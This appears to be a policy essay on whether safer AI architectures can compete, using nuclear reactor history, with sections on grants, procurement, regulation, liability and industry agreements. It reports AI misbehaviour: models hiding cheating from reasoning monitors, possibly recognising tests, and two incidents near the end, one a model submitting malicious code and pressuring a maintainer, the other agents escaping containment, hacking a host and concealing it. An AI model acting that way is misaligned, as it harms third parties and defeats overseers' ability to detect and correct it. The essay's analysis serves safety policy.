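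The argument about intelligence has mixed support. Language models still get much of their ability from learning to predict text, and developers later train them to act. A very capable predictor is therefore possible, which favors the Scientist AI. But anyone who has one can write a short program that repeatedly requests the next action from it and carries that action out. A utility could not have turned an MHTGR into a high-power reactor so easily. A design that is safe because it doesn't act needs some way to keep customers from adding the ability to act.

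Gwern lists factors that could slow the move to agents, including regulation, fear of rare disasters and the worry that many copies of one system could fail together. Some buyers probably have these concerns already. A bank that would be liable for a mistaken transfer may want a person to approve it, even if the approval takes longer than the rest of the process.

### Does safety sell?

Training on human feedback is the optimists' main example. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed the method to make models less harmful, but AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* argues that the leading labs adopted it because it made their products better. The essay quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that its "alignment interventions actually enhance the capabilities of large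 models".

AE Studio does this kind of research and wants more public funding for it, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its ten further examples are mixed. One method averages a model's weights from before and after training on human feedback, so that the model keeps more of its original abilities. Several others improve models' mathematics by having them check each step of a calculation or criticise wrong solutions. These are real improvements, but a company that cared nothing about safety would adopt them too. AE Studio concedes that not every safety technique will pay for itself.

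Reliable AI is still scarce enough to be worth paying for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.

Small gains in reliability matter a lot in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without an error 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will do so 90 percent of the time. A buyer with long jobs might prefer the more reliable agent even if it can't do the hardest tasks. A safer design that made fewer everyday mistakes could therefore sell well.

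But the market rewards only the safety that buyers can see. A customer notices within a day if an agent deletes the wrong file, but a hidden goal that a model acted on only in rare circumstances would go unnoticed for years. If LawZero is right, training on human feedback could itself produce such a goal.

Westinghouse made the same distinction in the AP1000. It kept passive cooling, which saved money, but gave up low power density because it had no such benefit. An AI company under commercial pressure would probably keep the parts of a safer design that prevent everyday errors and drop those that protect only against rare disasters.

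### First customers and better safeguards

The biggest advantage that safer AI designs have over safer reactors is probably that buyers can start small. The first buyer of a new AI model can try it on a few tasks and cancel the next month, whereas a new reactor's first buyer had to commit more than a billion dollars before learning whether it worked. Google also started small with Rust, introducing it one component at a time.

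The risk instead moves to the developer, who must pay for a large training run before anyone can tell whether the design is competitive. A method such as MONA can start from an existing model, so its first product would be fairly cheap to develop. The Scientist AI and a large weight-sparse model would both have to be trained from scratch. These are the AI designs most like PIUS, and they may need a sponsor for the same reason.

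Improving competitors are as much a problem for safer AI designs as they were for safer reactors. Anthropic's filters became far cheaper within a year, and in tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning already catch most cheating. Each improvement leaves less risk for a safer design to remove, just as improvements to light water reactors did for rival reactor designs.

That is a good reason to buy the standard product only if the safeguards cover the same hazard. Backup pumps and passive cooling both prevented the core from overheating, so engineers could compare them at least roughly. Filters do little about a model's own unintended goals. Gan's model also gives reason to doubt that more safety work can make up for speed. In that model, requiring each lab to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, instead of 5, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent if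 the labs keep racing. That result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

### Where the comparison fails

Some differences between reactors and AI give safer AI designs a better chance than the reactor history suggests. A second reactor costs nearly as much as the first, whereas copying a model adds only the cost of the computers that run it. A billion dollars of development spread over 10 million subscribers comes to $100 each, but it would have almost doubled the price of a single MHTGR plant. Customers also replace models within months, while utilities keep reactors for decades, so a safer AI design that loses this year can compete again next year.

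New hardware is an exception. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it pays for itself only if people will use it for more than three years. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 100- to 1,000-fold while engineers develop the chip. A safer design that needs its own chips therefore faces a problem much closer to the reactor makers'.

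Other differences make the reactor record too optimistic. AI has no equivalent of Argonne's tests on EBR-II, because a model that behaves well in every trial may still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. Outsiders may not even see the evidence that exists. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A company selling a safer design would have the same reason for secrecy, and buyers would have to take much of its safety case on trust.

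AI also has more major competitors than the American reactor market of the 1960s, where General Electric and Westinghouse could set the terms. Gan lists six American companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Five of them develop leading models, and there are rivals abroad. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra competitors usually make racing worse, and so does Gan. More developers also make it more likely that one will offer a product without the restrictions.

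Finally, a lead in AI may compound. Owning a better reactor did not help anyone design the next one faster, but AI companies use their models for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, according to METR's study, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Suppose a leading developer works twice as fast because of its model, while a developer with a safer but weaker model works only 1.5 times as fast. In a year, the leader would do research that used to take 24 months, and the other developer would do research that used to take 18. The gap would grow by six months' worth of work at the old pace, and it would keep growing as long as the difference in speed lasted.

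A developer's lead from having a better model may not last. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. If progress depends on the kind of judgement needed to design such tests, a better model gives its owner less of an advantage. A weaker developer can also learn from what others publish, or use a rival's model for its own research.

### When should a safer design win?

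A safer design has good prospects if it also removes something buyers dislike, such as frequent errors or extra checking. It should run on existing chips and start from an existing model, so its developer can release a first version quickly. It should be less than about three months behind the leader, or do work well within its ability, such as routine coding or customer service. Readable reasoning meets these conditions for now, because models that write out their steps are also better at difficult problems. MONA might meet them in office work, where an overseer can usually tell whether a step is useful.

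The most promising early market for safer designs that sacrifice more performance is buyers who pay for their own accidents. A company running an electricity grid could lose far more from one bad decision than it would gain from a slightly better plan, so it might accept a system a year behind the leader if someone could prove that the system would never take certain actions. There are probably too few such customers to change what the leading labs build, but they could pay for a first product.

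A safer design will probably lose if it is safe because it doesn't act, since customers can add that ability themselves or buy an agent from someone else. It will also struggle if it needs many times as much computing power, or if it guards mainly against a rare disaster that would harm everyone. Weight-sparse models have the computing problem, and the Scientist AI has the other two problems unless buyers use it to check other companies' agents. Safer designs have the worst prospects where a developer expects a small lead to grow, because a delay of even a few months could then lose it the market.

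## Which policies could bring a safer AI design into use?

Different safer AI designs need different policies. Nobody knows yet how capable LawZero's Scientist AI would be, so it needs money for a large trial. Readable reasoning is already in wide use, but developers may abandon it for reasoning in vectors. Grants can't prevent that, but purchasing rules, laws or an agreement among developers might. By the end of 2026, governments had paid for some early research, but no major law or agreement required a safer architecture.

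### Public money for a large trial

In June 2025 LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). LawZero later announced a Gates Foundation grant that took the total past $35 million. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised C$300 million, about six times that total. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

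These sums are large for a research group but small for an AI developer. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate what three companies spent on computing for research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a more recent figure for Anthropic.

| Spending | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, in total | 79 |
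| Canada and Germany's promise to LawZero | Up to 214 |
| Z.ai (China), research computing in one year | 216 |
| OpenAI, final training runs in 2024 | About 500 |
| OpenAI, all research computing in 2024 | About 5,000 |
| Anthropic, all computing in July to September 2026 | Nearly 10,000 |

*Compiled from Denain and Wu, Epoch AI and the funders' figures, assuming C$1.40 and £0.75 to the US dollar.*

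If LawZero spent the whole C$300 million on computing, it could match about a year of research at Z.ai, which releases its own language models, but Anthropic spends that much in two days.

Most of LawZero's computing would also have to go to experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of research computing at the three companies. The rest went to trying out ideas, producing training data and training models that the companies never released. At those shares, $214 million would leave about $21 million to $48 million for the final run. LawZero may need more experiments than most developers, because it can learn less from what has worked for standard models.

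Training costs are also rising. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, doubling roughly once a year. A grant spent over three years will therefore cover a much smaller share of the cost of a leading model at the end than at the start.

A useful trial could use models much smaller than the leading ones, however. LawZero could train its Predictor at several sizes, train standard models with the same amount of computing, and compare their accuracy and honesty. This would test LawZero's prediction that the design gets safer with more computing, and provide the first measurement of how much capability the design loses. C$300 million is probably enough for that, though not for a product that could compete with Anthropic's.

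Progress in standard AI has already overtaken one public programme in Britain. ARIA set aside £59 million for the programme, Safeguarded AI. It planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would find and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and hoped this would prove there was another path to powerful AI (ARIA, 2025). DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for one team to lead the machine learning work.

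ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025, before choosing a team. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA also dropped the second phase of its trials in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the idea that developers might refrain from making dangerous AI openly available.

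The money now goes to tools for checking mathematical proofs and to cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) lists grants of £2 million to £3.5 million per team for building secure systems that AI has verified, or for trying to break into them. This is sensible, since such tools will be useful whichever AI design is adopted. But the programme no longer aims to show that a different kind of AI is possible. The US Department of Energy made a similar choice in 1994, when it limited its reactor research to designs close to the market.

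Private investors will pay for an unusual design if they expect it to work better. AMI Labs raised S$1.3 billion (roughly US$1 billion) for AI that differs from today's language models. This is nearly five times what Canada and Germany promised LawZero. AMI Labs' chairman, Yann LeCun, says its prototypes have some common sense and that the technology will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable", according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. Public money is therefore most valuable for designs whose main benefit is safety, which investors have little reason to fund.

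### Promising to buy a safer model

A government could instead promise to buy a safer model if someone builds one. Unlike a grant, this promise costs the government nothing if the design fails, but the developer takes on that risk and will want to be paid for it.

Suppose a new design costs $1 billion to develop and has a one in four chance of meeting the buyer's requirements. The developer breaks even on average only if success brings in $4 billion of profit. For a change in training that costs $50 million and has an 80 percent chance of working, the profit needed is only $62.5 million. Guarantees therefore suit designs such as MONA, which can start from an existing model, better than they suit the Scientist AI.

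Governments already use contracts to influence how AI behaves. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order applies to a model's answers, but no large government buyer appears to require readable reasoning or any other safer architecture.

Besides requiring text that people can read, a contract for readable reasoning would have to forbid developers from penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, since OpenAI found that such penalties can lead a model to hide its cheating. It would also have to let inspectors check the training records. The contract could also include a test in which the agency gives the model chances to cheat, and a monitor that reads the reasoning must catch a set share of the attempts.

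Developers have a commercial reason to resist sharing a model's full reasoning. They often show customers only a summary, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. An agency could address this concern by running its monitor on the developer's computers, so that the full reasoning stays there.

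A larger problem is that a developer could make a version with readable reasoning for the government and sell a more capable one to everyone else. The contract would then protect the agency but have little effect on the market. Such a contract would work best while readable reasoning is still standard, because keeping it would be cheaper for developers than building a special product for the government.

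### What the law requires now

Most AI laws require developers to test their models and disclose the risks. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

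The European law comes closest to a design requirement in its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can oversee and stop them. A standard model with a good control panel could satisfy that rule. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions transparent reasoning and mathematical safety guarantees, but only as examples of what a developer might try.

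The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (OECD, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

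The ban proposed in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* depends mainly on what an AI can do. Their summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would stop Scientist AI's riskier competitors, but it could easily ban a successful Scientist AI too, even one that had no goals and never acted.

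The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. This part is closer to a design rule, because a developer could comply by leaving the trait out. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw existing systems. In November Casar made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Such a ban could help safer designs indirectly, by making it harder for a leading developer to use its models to increase its lead.

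A pause would help only designs that it exempted. If a safer model is a year behind the leader and work on both stops for a year, it will still be a year behind. If only work on the leader has to stop, the safer model could catch up.

### Rules that fit the incumbent

The NRC wrote its reactor rules assuming equipment that some safer reactors didn't have, and lawmakers could make the same kind of mistake with AI. The EU and California both use training compute to help decide which models are dangerous enough for extra rules. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶.

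These thresholds make sense for standard models, which generally become more capable with more computing. But a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the same capability, so it can face stricter rules than an equally capable standard model even though it is more readable. For example, a standard model trained with 10²⁴ calculations would be below both thresholds. A sparse model with the same abilities would need 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, so it would exceed the European threshold and reach or pass the Californian one.

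European law lets a developer argue that a model above the computing threshold doesn't pose a systemic risk, much as a reactor company could ask the NRC for an exemption. Regulators could instead measure capability directly and use computing only as a first filter, which would be simpler. But capability tests take time, and developers might train a model to do badly on them, so regulators have good reasons to keep a threshold that is easy to check.

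### Credit for safety that nobody has shown

Regulators could also make the opposite mistake and relax other protections too early because a design is supposed to be intrinsically safe. The MHTGR's developers wanted to leave out a containment before they had shown that the fuel was good enough. Regulators might similarly be tempted to exempt a system like the Scientist AI from outside testing or constant monitoring to make up for its lower capability, even though LawZero's mathematical argument for it depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

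A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence would have to be. Suppose the safeguards on a standard model catch a share *c* of its dangerous failures. A safer design has no such failures if the argument for it is right, and as many as the standard model if it is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that it is wrong. Without safeguards, the safer design is more dangerous than the standard model with safeguards whenever

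*p* > 1 − *c*

If the safeguards catch 80 percent of failures, removing them is justified only if the argument is more than 80 percent likely to hold. That threshold rises to 95 percent if they catch 95 percent, as OpenAI's monitor did for cheating on programming tasks. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to justify removing better safeguards. Keeping them on the safer design is better still, because a disaster then requires both the argument and the safeguards to fail.

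Customers could make the same mistake without any change in the rules. Modeling Cooperation calls this risk compensation: people take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as some drivers may do when they wear seat belts. A company that attaches LawZero's planned safety tool to an agent may then give the agent access to the company's bank accounts. Regulators could reduce this danger by granting credit in stages. For example, they might first allow a safer design into more sensitive work with all its safeguards in place, and remove a safeguard only after tests at full scale.

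### Would mandates freeze the technology or move it abroad?

Critics of design mandates usually object that they lock in whatever design is best when the law passes. If tools such as Anthropic's became good enough to translate vectors into words reliably, a law that required models to reason in words could stop a company from selling a faster model that reasoned in vectors and was just as easy to monitor.

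Lawmakers can avoid much of this by requiring a result instead of banning vectors. For example, a law could require that a monitor catch at least 90 percent of the sabotage attempts that testers provoke. Any design that passed would be legal. The NRC's new Part 53 takes a similar approach to reactors.

But this works only if the tests reveal the hazard. A model with a hidden goal might detect a test and behave well until it was over. A rule about the model's structure or training may be the only kind that works against that hazard, though it would be less flexible. Reviewing the rule every two or three years would limit the damage if it became outdated.

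Another objection is that strict rules would drive AI development abroad. A country can reduce this risk by regulating what companies sell there, wherever they built it. American double-hull rules applied to foreign tankers that called at American ports, and an AI law could likewise cover every model offered to customers in the United States or Europe.

Regulation is also easier because customers are concentrated among a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. For now, rules that covered OpenAI and Anthropic would affect a large part of the business. They would do much less about models that anyone can download, and sales rules would not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research. Controlling such models would take inspections or an international agreement, which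 Sanders and Casar's bill would require the government to pursue.

### Making developers pay for harm

Courts could make unsafe designs more expensive without a new mandate. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

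Most current designs for safer AI would do little about these legal claims. MONA and readable reasoning are aimed at unwanted plans, whereas the lawsuits mostly concern what a chatbot told vulnerable people. Developers can address that with better training, filters and age checks. The Scientist AI is a partial exception, because a system that gives only probabilities would be a poor companion for someone with delusions, though it would also lose the customers who want a companion.

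A successful safer design could make its competitors more liable. In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that the company could have used a reasonable alternative. A safer model already on sale would be strong evidence of one. Toolmakers were nervous about selling a few saws with brakes for the same reason. But cost would also matter, and a court is unlikely to call a model reasonable if it needs 100 times as much computing.

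Readable reasoning might increase a developer's legal risk. If a model wrote that a user seemed suicidal and then gave harmful advice, that written reasoning could be the best evidence against the company. A company that worried mainly about lawsuits might prefer reasoning that nobody could read. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring courts to presume against the developer when it can't show how its model reached a decision.

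Advertising a safer design also carries a legal risk, because the attorneys general are suing partly over safety claims they say were false. This risk should discourage false claims, but it might also lead cautious companies to keep quiet about real improvements.

Liability is weakest at deterring the largest disasters. A developer with $500 billion in assets that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it. Even if courts worked perfectly, liability would give the developer no reason to take the other nine-tenths into account.

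Insurance can reward safety more smoothly than lawsuits if insurers have enough data. If a company using AI agents has a 2 percent chance each year of a mistake that costs $1 million, its expected annual loss is $20,000, and a design that halved the chance would justify a discount of about $10,000 a year. Insurers can learn such figures from claims, but they have no claims from an AI takeover or anything like it, so they can't tell whether the Scientist AI deserves a discount for preventing one. Many insurers are wary even of ordinary AI risks, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

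### Can developers agree among themselves?

An agreement could help preserve readable reasoning, because each developer may want to keep it only if its rivals do. Suppose two labs each earn 100 from models that reason in readable text. If one switches to a model that reasons in vectors, it earns 115 and the other drops to 85. If both switch, each earns 100 again, but nobody can read either model's reasoning. Each lab earns more by switching whatever the other does, although both could keep readable reasoning and still earn 100 if they trusted each other.

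The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, doesn't include such a promise. Its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to disclose their models' abilities and known risks. They also promise to build in ways to shut models down, including during training, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text mentions safer design only where it states that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety from the design phase onwards, and it doesn't name any incentives.

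The declaration also acknowledges the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This danger is a good argument for intrinsic safety, because someone who downloads a standard model can remove its refusals but can't so easily restore knowledge that the developer left out of the training data. The argument doesn't extend to a design that is safe only because it doesn't act.

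OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed Macron's Paris Call, and LawZero supports it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The declaration sets no common limits on risk. Even a promise to keep reasoning readable would have been weak without Google's signature, because the other labs would still have feared losing customers to Google.

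American developers also have to consider antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

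Safety is not a reliable defence in such cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

An agreement among developers to keep their models' reasoning readable would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than one that kept a faster kind of model off the market, because customers could argue that the second had denied them a better product. Industries often set common technical standards, and developers who agreed on readable reasoning could still compete on price and ability. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance that named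 readable reasoning as an acceptable subject for a standard might be enough. A law requiring readable reasoning from every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

### Will incidents change minds?

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

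This is the kind of failure that safer architectures are meant to prevent, because the model could evidently recognise harm and still cause it. But a buyer could reasonably decide just to keep the model's safeguards against cyberattacks on, since the institute had switched them off and given the model internet access. Upgrading also looks like an easy solution, because newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. However, these newer models said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

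Another incident has already influenced lawmakers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when he announced his bill. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Axios said it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

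The Exxon Valdez spill led to a law within 17 months, but that accident did obvious damage, and shipbuilders already knew how to build a double hull. The institute's incident harmed nobody, and Congress has no proven alternative AI design to require. Lawmakers who want to respond can demand more testing, as most existing laws do, or try to stop development, as Sanders and Casar propose.

A serious accident would create more pressure, but it might hurt safer designs too, as Fukushima hurt the AP1000. The effect could depend on whether someone had already tested an alternative at a useful scale. Such a trial would take years, so governments would have to fund it before knowing whether they would need it.
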